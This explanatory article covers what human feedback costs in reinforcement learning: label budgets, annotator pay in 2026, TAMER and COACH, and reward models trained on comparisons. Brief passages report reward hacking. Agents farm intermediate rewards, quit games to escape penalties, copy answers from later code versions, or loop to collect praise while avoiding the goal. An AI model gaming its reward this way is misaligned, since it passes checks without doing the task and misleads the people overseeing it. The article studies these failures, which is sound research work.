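# Human supervision in reinforcement learning: what it costs and how methods reduce it

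## What human supervision is in reinforcement learning, and what it costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves at a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a physics simulator, a workshop with a robot arm, or a computer on which a language model edits files. In each environment step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment responds. The agent's experience is usually measured in these steps. The rule the agent uses to pick its next action is its policy, which is now nearly always a neural network.

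After a step, the agent may receive a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. A good action sometimes lowers the immediate reward but leads to higher rewards later, so the agent tries to maximize the return, the sum of all future rewards, in which later rewards usually count slightly less. With a discount factor γ slightly below 1, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. Training changes the policy so that actions followed by high returns become more likely.

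On-policy algorithms learn only from steps that the current policy has just taken, and discard them after each update. Off-policy algorithms also learn from steps taken by earlier versions of the policy, storing them in a replay buffer. Reuse matters most where steps are hard to collect, as on a physical robot. Many researchers prefer on-policy methods in fast simulators, where new steps are easy to collect, because these methods are simpler.

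People enter this loop through the reward. In a game, a program can read the reward from the score counter, but many tasks have no such counter, so a person must judge the agent's behaviour or show it what to do. A label is one judgement, such as a score, a comparison or a mark of success, and a query is a request for one label. An agent may need millions of steps, while a person can judge a few hundred to a thousand pieces of behaviour in an hour.

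### Why a task may have no programmable reward

Nobody has a formula for a reward function that would suit a household robot or a car in busy city traffic, two examples from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Even when a designer can define success, an agent may succeed too rarely to learn from it. A robot that moves at random will almost never set a table, so it will almost never receive a reward for a finished one. Designers then add rewards for partial progress, a practice known as reward shaping, but agents can exploit these rewards. The survey cites agents that kept collecting intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to escape negative rewards. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent increases its reward without completing the task.

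The same difficulty arises with language models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), described software engineering as the exception among office work, because a computer can check whether code compiles and prints what it should. There is no objective test of whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to describe in detail what good work in their field looks like.

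In software too, a test may not be enough to judge a solution. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training environments. One researcher told them that many solutions pass the unit tests but only some show sound engineering judgement. Another described models that looked up the answer in later versions of the same code. So even where a programmed reward exists, a person still has to at least check whether it rewards the right thing.

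### What a person can give the agent

| Signal | What the person does | Rough time | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Rates one step or a short stretch of behaviour | One to a few seconds | How good that behaviour was, on the person's own scale |
| Comparison | Watches two clips and picks the better one | About 4 seconds for very short clips | Which of the two is better, but not by how much |
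| Demonstration | Performs the task | As long as the task takes, plus practice | Which actions a competent person takes |
| Correction | Replaces a flawed action or answer with a better one | Seconds for a movement, minutes for a text | What was wrong, and one improvement |
| Intervention | Watches training and blocks an action or takes control | Seconds per takeover, plus all the watching | Which situations lead to trouble, and often a way out |
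| Written criteria | Lists what a good result must contain | Several hours per task | A standard for scoring any number of attempts |

Most of these times are order-of-magnitude estimates. The time for comparisons fits the set-up in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine Atari video games without letting them see the score. Annotators compared pairs of clips, each 25 agent steps or about 1.7 seconds long. Watching both in turn takes about 3.4 seconds, so 4 seconds leaves little time for reflection. The time for written criteria comes from a project that 凤凰网 described, in which several hundred people invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers later reviewed the result.

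The table leaves out some signals that Kaufmann and colleagues include, such as rankings of more than two clips, comments in ordinary language, and implicit feedback, which people give without meaning to teach.

Demonstrating a task requires being able to do it, whereas judging only requires recognising a good result. An agent that only imitates can hardly outperform the person it imitates, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often demonstrate something other than what they would want a machine to do. The goal is also hard to infer from demonstrations alone, because several goals can explain the same behaviour.

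Judgements also have a weakness, because a person can only judge what the agent has already done. In two of the Atari games, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, Ibarz and colleagues saw no progress from comparisons without demonstrations, because the agent never happened to do anything worth preferring. In *Q\*bert*, demonstrations plus 1,100 comparisons beat 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations, and across their experiments demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In the racing game *Enduro*, however, the demonstrator played rather poorly, and the demonstrations made the agent's performance worse.

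### Two budgets: environment steps and human time

The cost of supervision in hours follows from a simple identity:

**human time = time per label × number of labels**

Suppose a person scores every step of a training run of 10 million steps, at one second each. The work takes about 2,780 hours, well over a year of full-time employment. At an ordinary wage of, say, $20 an hour, it costs about $55,600. Experts cost more. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a daily survey by the job board AITraining.jobs, gives a median advertised rate of $90 an hour for mathematics and science work open to US residents, as of early December 2026. At that rate, the scoring costs $250,000. These figures cover a single run. If a researcher changes one setting and trains again, the new policy behaves differently, so its steps have to be scored from the beginning.

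Ibarz and colleagues ran their agents for 50 million steps, five times as many, and used 6,800 comparisons in the largest of their four labeling schedules. At 4 seconds each, those comparisons would take about 7.6 hours. Watching all 50 million steps at normal playing speed would take about 940 hours, and scoring every step at one second each would take about 13,900. The clips people compared covered at most 0.7% of what the agents did. For the rest, the rewards came from a reward model, a network trained on the labels to predict the reward a person would give.

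This method takes a very large number of environment steps to learn a video game, but those steps are easy to get because a simulator can run day and night. A robot arm that acts ten times a second and learns a task in 20 hours would take 720,000 steps, about one seventieth of the Atari budget. If an operator stood beside it the whole time, however, it would use more than two and a half times as much human time. The robot's method is more efficient when measured in steps, but it might not be for a researcher who has to pay the operator.

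Reports of efficiency should therefore state the unit. Sample efficiency usually means performance per environment step, and feedback efficiency means performance per label or per hour of human time. The two sometimes improve together. If a person watches every step, an off-policy algorithm that halves the steps also halves the time spent watching. But if the experimenter has fixed the number of comparisons in advance, the same algorithm saves only machine time.

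The "time per label" in the identity also has to include waiting time when someone must stand by. An operator who steps in for five seconds every ten minutes spends ten minutes per intervention. When people can label in batches, whenever it suits them, only the labeling time counts. Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey to methods that allow this, where the agent doesn't have to wait for the person and the person doesn't have to be present continuously.

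### Simulated teachers

Much published work on learning from "human feedback" uses very little feedback from humans. Instead, the experimenter chooses a task that has a programmable reward, hides that reward from the agent, and writes a program that uses it to answer queries. Given two clips, the program picks the one with the higher total hidden reward. Such a program is a simulated teacher. Ibarz and colleagues call theirs a synthetic oracle and used it to answer the queries in most of their experiments.

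The amount of labelling required explains the choice. They tested three training set-ups that use comparisons, each with four label schedules, on nine games, and ran every experiment three times. That makes 324 runs and roughly a million labels, which would take people close to 1,200 hours at 4 seconds a label. Real people supplied labels for only one set-up, and for only two of its four schedules. They were contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, and were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clips.

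A simulated teacher also makes results easier to evaluate, because the task has a true score. The experimenter can measure how well the trained agent performs and how far the reward model departs from that score. Both are harder to measure in a task without a programmable reward.

The drawback is that the program differs from a person in ways that affect cost. It does not tire or lose track of the instructions, it makes errors only if the experimenter adds them, and its labels are based on exactly the quantity the experimenter later uses to grade the agent. It is also available only for tasks that never needed a human teacher. A paper that reports how many simulated labels were enough has established one factor of the identity, under favourable conditions. Only an experiment with people can show how long a person would take over each label and how many more labels a fallible person would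 have to give.

### How much an hour of comparisons can convey

Information theory sets an upper limit on how much information a label can carry. The answer to a two-choice question carries one bit if both choices were equally likely beforehand, and less if one was more likely. A person who takes 4 seconds per comparison gives 900 answers an hour, and therefore at most 900 bits.

People make mistakes, which reduces the information their answers provide. If a fraction p of the answers is wrong at random, each answer loses H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits. At an error rate of 5%, the loss is 0.29 bits, so each comparison provides about 0.71 bits and an hour of comparisons provides about 640 bits.

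Predictable questions yield even less information for the person's time. Suppose the reward model correctly estimates a 90% chance that the first clip is better. A person with a 5% error rate will then pick that clip 86% of the time. Each answer carries 0.58 bit, but 0.29 bit of that is noise, which leaves about 0.3 bit of information about the person's preference. An hour of such questions yields about 270 bits.

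Ibarz and colleagues put the rate at "only a few hundred bits per hour per human". They do not show a derivation, but the figure agrees with this calculation for any realistic mix of errors and easy questions. Their annotators could also declare a tie, which slightly raises the theoretical maximum, or mark two clips as impossible to compare. The experimenters dropped those pairs, so the time spent on them was lost.

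A comparison with two possible answers provides at most one bit, so 6,800 comparisons contain at most 6,800 bits, or 850 bytes, the length of a short e-mail. A neural network can easily memorise that much without learning anything general. Ibarz and colleagues took several precautions against this, such as adding noise to the reward model's input images.

A demonstration can carry far more information than a comparison. An Atari joystick allows 18 actions, so each step of human play could carry at most log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits. At roughly 15 steps a second, an hour of play could carry over 200,000 bits. The real figure is much lower, because a player who holds the stick to the left for two seconds has made one decision, not thirty, and because part of the information reflects the player's habits. The difference is still large enough that it is unsurprising that a few recorded games could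 replace half the comparison work.

### What human labels cost in 2026

The most systematic pay data come from job advertisements. AITraining.jobs collects listings from the public job boards of platforms that hire people to train AI models, and on 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. The median rates it calculates for each platform differ greatly.

| Field | Lowest platform median, per hour | Highest platform median, per hour |
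|---|---|---|
| English-language work | $12 | $160 |
| Software and IT | $30 | $110 |
| Law | $20 | $141 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 | $180 |
| Medicine and nursing | $37 | $180 |

Some of this spread reflects where the platforms recruit, because the table covers jobs in all countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the top platform's median in a typical line of work was 4.35 times the bottom platform's. For law, medicine and finance together, the range was $24 to $300.

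Press reports tend to quote the highest pay rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays a Bloomberg story about recruiters who offered up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. At Labelbox, one supplier, about 20% of contractors earned more than $90 an hour and nearly 10% earned more than $120, according to company figures reported by the news site ForkLog. A rate of $90 an hour is therefore fair for an expert in 2026 but high for the average contractor.

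Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals to write and grade training material, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 per person per day, or an hour or two of work at expert rates. The total is consistent with a financial document obtained by the technology publication The Information and reported in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, had reached an annual pace of $2 billion by June, and passes about two thirds of its revenue on to contractors. At the June pace, contractors would receive about $3.7 million a day.

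The contractor's wage is only part of what a laboratory pays. If an expert spends four hours on a task with written criteria at $90 an hour, the wage is $360, and at Mercor's ratio the customer would pay about $540. That is well within the $200 to $2,000 per training task that several interviewees reported to Barber and Denain. They also reported $20,000 for rare and complex software tasks. The environment around the task costs extra, about $20,000 for a replica of a simple website and around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like the messaging program Slack. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that finding experts was the easier part, and that managing them and checking their work held production back.

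### Human data against computing power

Whether human labelling or computing costs more in training depends on which computing is counted. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, compares the total 2024 revenue of the large labelling companies with the computing cost of the final training runs of well-known models from that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The labelling revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost. The paper also examines SkyRL-SQL, a model that translates questions into database queries. Its training used $360 of computing and 600 annotated examples, which the paper values at $60,000.

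The comparison is uneven, though, because it sets the labelling companies' revenue from all their customers against the computing cost of only the final runs of a handful of models. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that they leave out the earlier experiments and failed attempts. The $60,000 figure is also based on an assumed price of about $100 per example. A narrower claim is still plausible: for a small, well-directed training run, the examples can cost far more than the computing.

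For whole companies the order is reversed. Epoch AI, a research group, broke down the 2025 expenses of three developers. Its categories do not list human data separately, but they do put an upper limit on how much the developers spent on it.

| Company and period | Computing for research and training | All expenses other than computing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4,100 million | $2,900 million |
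| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $134 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $120 million |

If the last column includes spending on human data, each of these companies must have spent less on it than on computing for research and training, and probably much less, because the column also covers salaries, offices and other expenses. The figures for Anthropic are the least certain, because Epoch AI estimated them from press reports of internal projections and had to assume that all spending on "training" was for computing. MiniMax and Z.ai published their figures when they went public.

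Computing budgets have since grown very fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though this includes the cost of serving customers. No comparably solid total exists for human data. *A Stargate for Data*, by the blogger willdepue, estimates that all laboratories together pay outside data vendors roughly $7 billion a year, but doesn't show how it reached that figure. Accounts of OpenAI's plans disagree. ForkLog gives about $1 billion for experts and training environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030, whereas PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* mentions a forecast of $500 million a year for training data, followed by a decline. The two forecasts may well cover different things. Even the highest of these figures, $8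 billion, is less than half of the $19 billion that OpenAI would spend on computing for research and development in 2026, according to a projection Barber and Denain cite.

The two costs are much closer for a single task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates the cost of the computing that one task uses. The model makes 64 attempts at the task, each using 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), at $15 per million tokens. That comes to $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the task is used five times over its lifetime, compared with a purchase price of $200 to $2,000. The token price and the number of uses are assumptions, and Mechanize has an interest in the conclusion that laboratories should pay more for good tasks. The estimate also illustrates how an expert can write criteria once and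 have them applied to many attempts. If the task took four hours to write and was used for 320 attempts over its lifetime, each scored attempt took 45 seconds of human work.

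## People rewarding an agent while it acts

In the oldest form of human supervision in reinforcement learning, a person watches the agent act and immediately approves or disapproves, usually by pressing one of two keys. The designer has to decide whether to treat a key press as a reward to maximize, a judgment of a single action, or a signal that the agent has just done better or worse than usual. The same key presses can lead to a good policy under one interpretation and a useless one under another.

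### TAMER: predicting the trainer's approval

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treated each key press as a verdict on a recent action. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the signal the trainer would give if the agent took action a in situation s. In every environment step, the program runs through a short loop:

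1. It adds up the approvals and disapprovals since the last step, which gives a number h.
2. If h is not zero, it computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) for the action just taken and adjusts the model slightly to reduce that error.
3. It predicts the signal for every action available in the new situation and takes the action with the highest prediction.

The program skips the adjustment when h is zero, because a silent trainer may have stopped paying attention or left. It also needs no random exploration. If the trainer keeps disapproving of an action, the prediction for that action eventually falls below the prediction for another, and the agent tries the other one. This fails if there is a good action the trainer doesn't know about.

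People take at least 0.2 seconds to react, and by then a fast agent has already taken another action. TAMER therefore spreads each signal over several recent steps, in proportion to the probability that the trainer meant each one. In one test, a simulated car acted every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed a reaction time between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with all values equally likely. If a key press arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. TAMER compares the signal with the average of its predictions for these steps, using the same weights.

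A TAMER agent tries to maximize only the next signal. In the notation of the previous section, its discount factor γ is 0, whereas γ is rarely below 0.9 when a program supplies the reward. It doesn't have to look ahead to later rewards, as an ordinary agent does, because the human trainer has already considered the long-term consequences. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land where it will block a row disapproves immediately, without waiting for the game to be lost. The agent therefore only has to predict the trainer's signal, which is much easier than maximizing a sum of future rewards.

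The disadvantage is that the agent learns what to do in each situation without learning what the goal is. The trainer has to micromanage the agent, as Knox and Stone (2014) put it in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, and teach it again if something blocks the usual route.

### What fifteen minutes of feedback can achieve

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. The trainers practiced and got some advice on strategy before the main session, which Knox and Stone told them would take about 15 minutes. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. A competing program that learned from the game's score needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Human feedback made early learning much faster, but programs that searched directly for good policies eventually did far better. One cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000 games.

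The car had to rock back and forth between two hills until it had enough momentum to climb out. Nineteen people trained agents on this task, and on average their agents beat a well-tuned conventional algorithm for the first five attempts and then did about equally well. The five worst trainers' agents did somewhat worse than the algorithm. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

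These agents used a weighted sum of features as their model, which is too simple for an agent that sees only a screen image. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network and limited the feedback it needed in two ways. Before anyone gave feedback, they trained part of the network on images from random play to compress 51,200 pixel values into 100 numbers. They also stored every feedback signal in a replay buffer and reused it, updating the model every 10 steps although trainers gave a signal only about every 25 steps.

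The test was the Atari game *Bowling*. Each of nine trainers played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 feedback signals. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after 7 minutes and a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up better than their trainers, and the other three matched them. The original TAMER failed on the same images. Conventional deep reinforcement learning had reached only 35 to 70 of 270 possible points, even after tens of millions of steps.

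*Bowling* suits this method unusually well. The player chooses a position, releases the ball and can make it spin once. A few seconds later, the trainer sees how many pins have fallen. The trainers waited for this result, so their signals came 2 to 4 seconds after the actions that mattered. The agents learned less well when Warnell and colleagues assumed shorter delays. They tested no other game, because data from human trainers are hard to collect.

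### COACH: feedback depends on what the agent usually does

TAMER is based on the assumption that an action deserves the same signal whenever it occurs, although Knox and Stone already suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) with people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace. The participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. In the first two rounds, some people saw a dog that crossed the forbidden squares, some saw one that took a detour around them, and some saw one that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

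People rewarded or punished the same step depending on what the dog had done before. They rated each step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). For the first step of the third round, the median rating was 24 if the dog had previously been bad, −23.5 if it had always taken the detour, and −18 if it had previously taken the best route.

Reinforcement learning has a quantity that behaves in a similar way, called the advantage:

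**A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)**

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows that policy from state s onwards. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is positive when action a is better than what the agent usually does, and it shrinks towards zero as that action becomes the agent's usual choice.

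The dog experiment only partly fits this. A dog that repeats its usual detour does no better or worse than usual, so its advantage is zero, yet people punished it. They seem to have judged the dog against the goal as well as its past behaviour.

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, or COACH. In a conventional actor-critic algorithm, one part of the program picks the actions and another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse than usual each one turned out. In COACH, the trainer takes the place of the critic. After a signal f, the program changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ by

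**Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)**

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, ∇π(s, a) is the direction to change θ to make that action more likely, and α is the step size. Dividing by π prevents actions from gaining extra weight just because the agent takes them more often. If the signals equal the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. A real trainer cannot see the agent's probabilities and has to estimate them from its behaviour.

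### The same action, first praised and then ignored

Suppose a robot should stay still when it sees a ball. Staying gives a return of 10, and moving forward gives 2. While the robot chooses each action half the time, its expected return is 6, so staying has an advantage of 4. Once it stays 95% of the time, its expected return is 9.6 and the advantage is only 0.4. A trainer who rewards improvement will therefore praise the robot for staying at first but later stop praising it.

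In this example, TAMER starts by predicting a signal of 2 for both actions and moves its prediction halfway towards each new signal. COACH starts with a 50% chance π of staying, where π = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and θ is the only number it adjusts. Its step size is 0.5.

| Signal for staying | TAMER's prediction for staying | The same, if silence counts as 0 | COACH's probability of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
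| None yet | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| +4 | 3 | 3 | 73% |
| +4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 82% |
| Silence | 3.5 | 1.75 | 82% |

The original TAMER skips silent steps, so the robot keeps choosing to stay. If the program counts silence as a signal of 0, as in Knox and Stone's later grid-world experiments, the prediction for staying falls below the prediction of 2 for moving, and the robot moves. COACH multiplies its update by the signal, so silence produces no update.

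Weak praise can also make the original TAMER abandon the action being praised. If the trainer gives +1 twice instead of giving no feedback, the prediction drops to 2.25 and then to about 1.6, and the robot moves forward even though the trainer has only praised it for staying. Under COACH, the same praise raises the probability of staying to 84% and then 85%.

MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They gave it many rapid rewards for staying near a ball, then taught it to move towards a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but it drove off after they rewarded it once for staying.

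With COACH, the same robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes including the time to check the result. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so the program matched each signal to the action six steps earlier, and to older actions with declining weight. A signal of +4 reached further back, and an action two minutes old still received about 70% of the full weight. The trainer used this signal in a technique borrowed from animal training. The robot learned to follow the ball, then followed it to the cylinder and received +4 on arrival. After that, it went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the two that combined several skills. However, the trainer was one of the paper's co-authors and used teaching strategies that COACH is designed to exploit, so the times may not hold for ordinary users.

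*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to raw images in *Minecraft*, again with additions to keep the number of human signals low.

A simpler reading is that each signal marks an action as right or wrong. A survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), describes a method called Advise that assumes the trainer is correct with some fixed probability. If that probability is 80% and an action has two more "right" than "wrong" labels, Advise calculates the chance that the action is correct as 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%. Zhang and colleagues report that, in tests with simulated feedback, the success of such methods depended critically on whether the feedback had the meaning the method assumed. That meaning can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions given.

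### Too much praise, and then silence

People training an agent reward it more than they punish it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone added up the signals from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or the car task. Forty-five had given more reward than punishment, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines per game gave more reward than punishment. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 people rewarded more often than they punished in the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst.

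This is harmless if the agent only predicts the next signal, but it is a serious problem if the agent maximizes the sum of future signals in a task that ends at a goal. Suppose an agent can walk in a circle and collect an average of 0.5 points of praise per step. Walking in that circle forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50 points with γ = 0.99, and its value is infinite with γ = 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode and the praise, so the agent may avoid the goal however strongly the trainer rewards it for arriving. Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem.

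To test the explanation, the researchers took models that predicted the praise of 19 people who had trained the car, and let a conventional algorithm maximize the predicted praise. All 19 agents got the worst possible score with γ = 1, and 18 did with γ = 0.99. All 19 also collected more predicted praise with γ = 1 than with γ = 0. However, the trainers had worked with an agent that used γ = 0, and might have taught an agent with a higher γ differently.

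A second experiment removed that difference. Forty-two people trained an agent to cross a small grid, with γ set from the start to one of five values. Success fell steadily as γ rose. Some trainers adapted, and with γ at 0.99 or above most punished more than they rewarded. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one loop with positive total reward.

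In a 2014 article, Knox and Stone describe a partial solution. They sent the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal, without telling it that the episode had ended, so reaching the goal no longer cut off future praise. Agents with γ = 0.99 then learned well. They also learned about the goal's location, which helped when the environment changed. But these agents had a map of all 30 squares and recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step. When agents mostly updated the squares near them, as many algorithms for larger tasks do, performance dropped again.

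An agent that adds up praise also seems to misread what people mean by it. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with a virtual animal in which people's feedback looked more like comments on individual actions than like rewards for a learner to maximize.

Trainers also give less feedback as a session goes on. In Tetris, most had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent could not get any better, even though Knox and Stone had offered a prize to the best trainer. Boredom and tiredness could also reduce feedback. The dog experiment shows that people adjust their feedback to the agent's skill, but not how much of the decline this explains. The training sessions for Tetris, bowling and robots lasted about 15 minutes or less, so they give little evidence about how well someone would teach after two hours.

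### Asking for feedback or waiting for it

One way to deal with silence is to prompt the person. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared prompted and volunteered feedback in a virtual-reality workshop. Participants sorted crates that a robot fetched and carried across the paths of two other robots. They used a pop-up to give a thumb up or down for whether the robot had kept enough distance. For 21 people, the pop-up appeared after every third crate that the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened it whenever they wanted. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes.

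| | Prompted | Volunteered |
|---|---|---|
| Average answers per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of positive answers | 93% | 78% |
| Maximum information per answer | 0.37 bits | 0.76 bits |
| Maximum information per person | 3.4 bits | 4.0 bits |

The last two rows follow from the first two by the information formula in the previous section. Prompting produced more answers, but they were so uniformly positive that together they could carry slightly less information.

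The volunteered answers also agreed more closely with people's later questionnaire responses about how safe they had felt. There was only weak evidence that the volunteered answers better reflected how close the robot had come to colliding with the person. Mental effort and time per answer did not differ clearly between the groups.

Better-designed prompts would probably have done better. These appeared just after the robot had completed a delivery, when people may have been inclined to approve. The robots also stopped automatically before a collision, so the distance was always literally sufficient. The robot never learned from the answers, so the experiment measured the quality of the feedback but not its effect on training. Coroiu and colleagues also excluded four people who gave no feedback, but any system that relies on volunteers runs the risk that some will give none.

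The number of signals people give matters as much as the timing. The people who trained the *Bowling* agents gave about 1,000 signals in 15 minutes because they had nothing else to do, while people who had crates to sort gave five to nine.

### Reading approval from a face or a brain

Researchers have tried to collect feedback without key presses. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews systems that infer approval from facial expressions, body language, tone of voice or brain activity. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up an error-related potential, a dip in voltage 80 to 300 milliseconds after a person notices a mistake, followed by a peak at 200 to 500 milliseconds. A program can treat this pattern as disapproval, even if the person did not mean to send a signal.

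The pattern is hard to detect in a single reading because other brain activity and noise overlap with it. Poole and Lee illustrate it with an average of 185 trials from one person, whereas an agent in training needs feedback on the action it has just taken. Even perfect detection would save the person only the key press, because they would still have to watch the agent.

### Which tasks are worth watching

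Live feedback works best when an action's consequences show within a few seconds and the agent needs only minutes to learn. It also helps if the agent acts slowly. In Tetris, with less than one action per second, trainers could judge every move. With a robot that acts 30 times a second, they can judge only short stretches of behaviour, and the program has to estimate which actions the feedback applies to.

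Live feedback quickly becomes impractical for longer training. The *Bowling* agents acted about 20 times a second, so 15 minutes covered roughly 18,000 steps, compared with 50 million in the Atari runs of the previous section. A simulator can run faster than real time or in many copies at once, but live feedback limits it to one copy at a speed the trainer can judge.

Pre-training can shorten the part of training that a person has to watch. In the 20 studies of human-robot collaboration that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, developers often trained the robot in simulation before using human feedback to adapt it to its users. Half of the studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, so there is little evidence about how well this works with larger groups.

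When the trainer leaves, a TAMER agent keeps acting on its predictions, but it stops improving. Its model predicts which action the trainer would approve of now, and the agent already takes that action. To improve without supervision, an agent needs a model of what the person wants to achieve, such as a reward model trained on comparisons, and an algorithm that can look further ahead than the next signal.

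## Reward models that stand in for the person

A reward model trained on a few hundred or a few thousand labels can supply the rewards for millions of steps, so the agent can train for days while nobody watches. As the agent improves, it begins to do things that the labels don't cover, so people keep labeling samples of its new behaviour, and the reward model keeps training on the new labels.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

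Suppose a person has watched two clips and picked one. The reward model assigns a number to every step of each clip, and adding up these numbers gives a total for each clip, R₁ and R₂. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, converts the totals into the probability that the person prefers clip 1:

**P₁ = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)**

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. It is 50% if the totals are equal, 73% if clip 1 is ahead by 1, and 95% if clip 1 is ahead by 3. Elo ratings predict chess results in much the same way.

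Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the answers people gave. It minimizes the loss

**loss = −Σ (μ₁ ln P₁ + μ₂ ln P₂)**

where the sum runs over all the stored comparisons and P₂ = 1 − P₁. If the person chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the person chose clip 2, the values are the other way round, and for a tie both are 0.5.

For example, a person might compare two clips of three steps each, much shorter than in a real experiment. The reward model predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the steps of clip 1, a total of 1.5. For clip 2 it predicts 0.4, 0.1 and 0, a total of 0.5. The predicted probability that the person chooses clip 1 is therefore e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^0.5), or 73%. If the person chooses clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and training raises the predictions for clip 1 slightly and lowers those for clip 2 slightly. If the person chooses clip 2, the loss is 1.31,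 and training moves the predictions in the opposite direction, 2.7 times as strongly.

The label does not show which of the three steps led the person to prefer one clip, so training adjusts the predicted reward for all three by the same amount. Over many comparisons, though, the predicted reward for a step that often occurs in preferred clips rises more than it falls. The reward model is a neural network, so changing its prediction for one situation also changes its predictions for similar ones, including many that no person has seen.

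A comparison between clips with rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as one between clips with rewards of 10 and 100. Ibarz and colleagues point out that the reward model can learn the difference in size only if it is also trained on pairs with rewards in between. Comparisons do avoid the excess praise that people give when they press reward and punishment keys live, because one clip can win only if the other loses. The zero point of the learned rewards is arbitrary, so experimenters usually shift them to an average of zero.

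The formula also assumes that only the two totals affect the answer. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests this assumption on comparisons of texts. Its more flexible formula lets the odds depend on the individual labeler, how closely related the sources of the two texts are, and which text the labeler saw first.

### 700 comparisons for a robot, 5,500 for a video game

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, were the first to make this approach work for tasks that need deep neural networks and millions of steps. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

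1. The agent acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm changes its policy to increase the predicted reward.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips out of the agent's behaviour and sends them to a person. It favours pairs on which several separately trained reward models disagree.
3. The reward model trains on the person's answers, and the agent receives the updated version.

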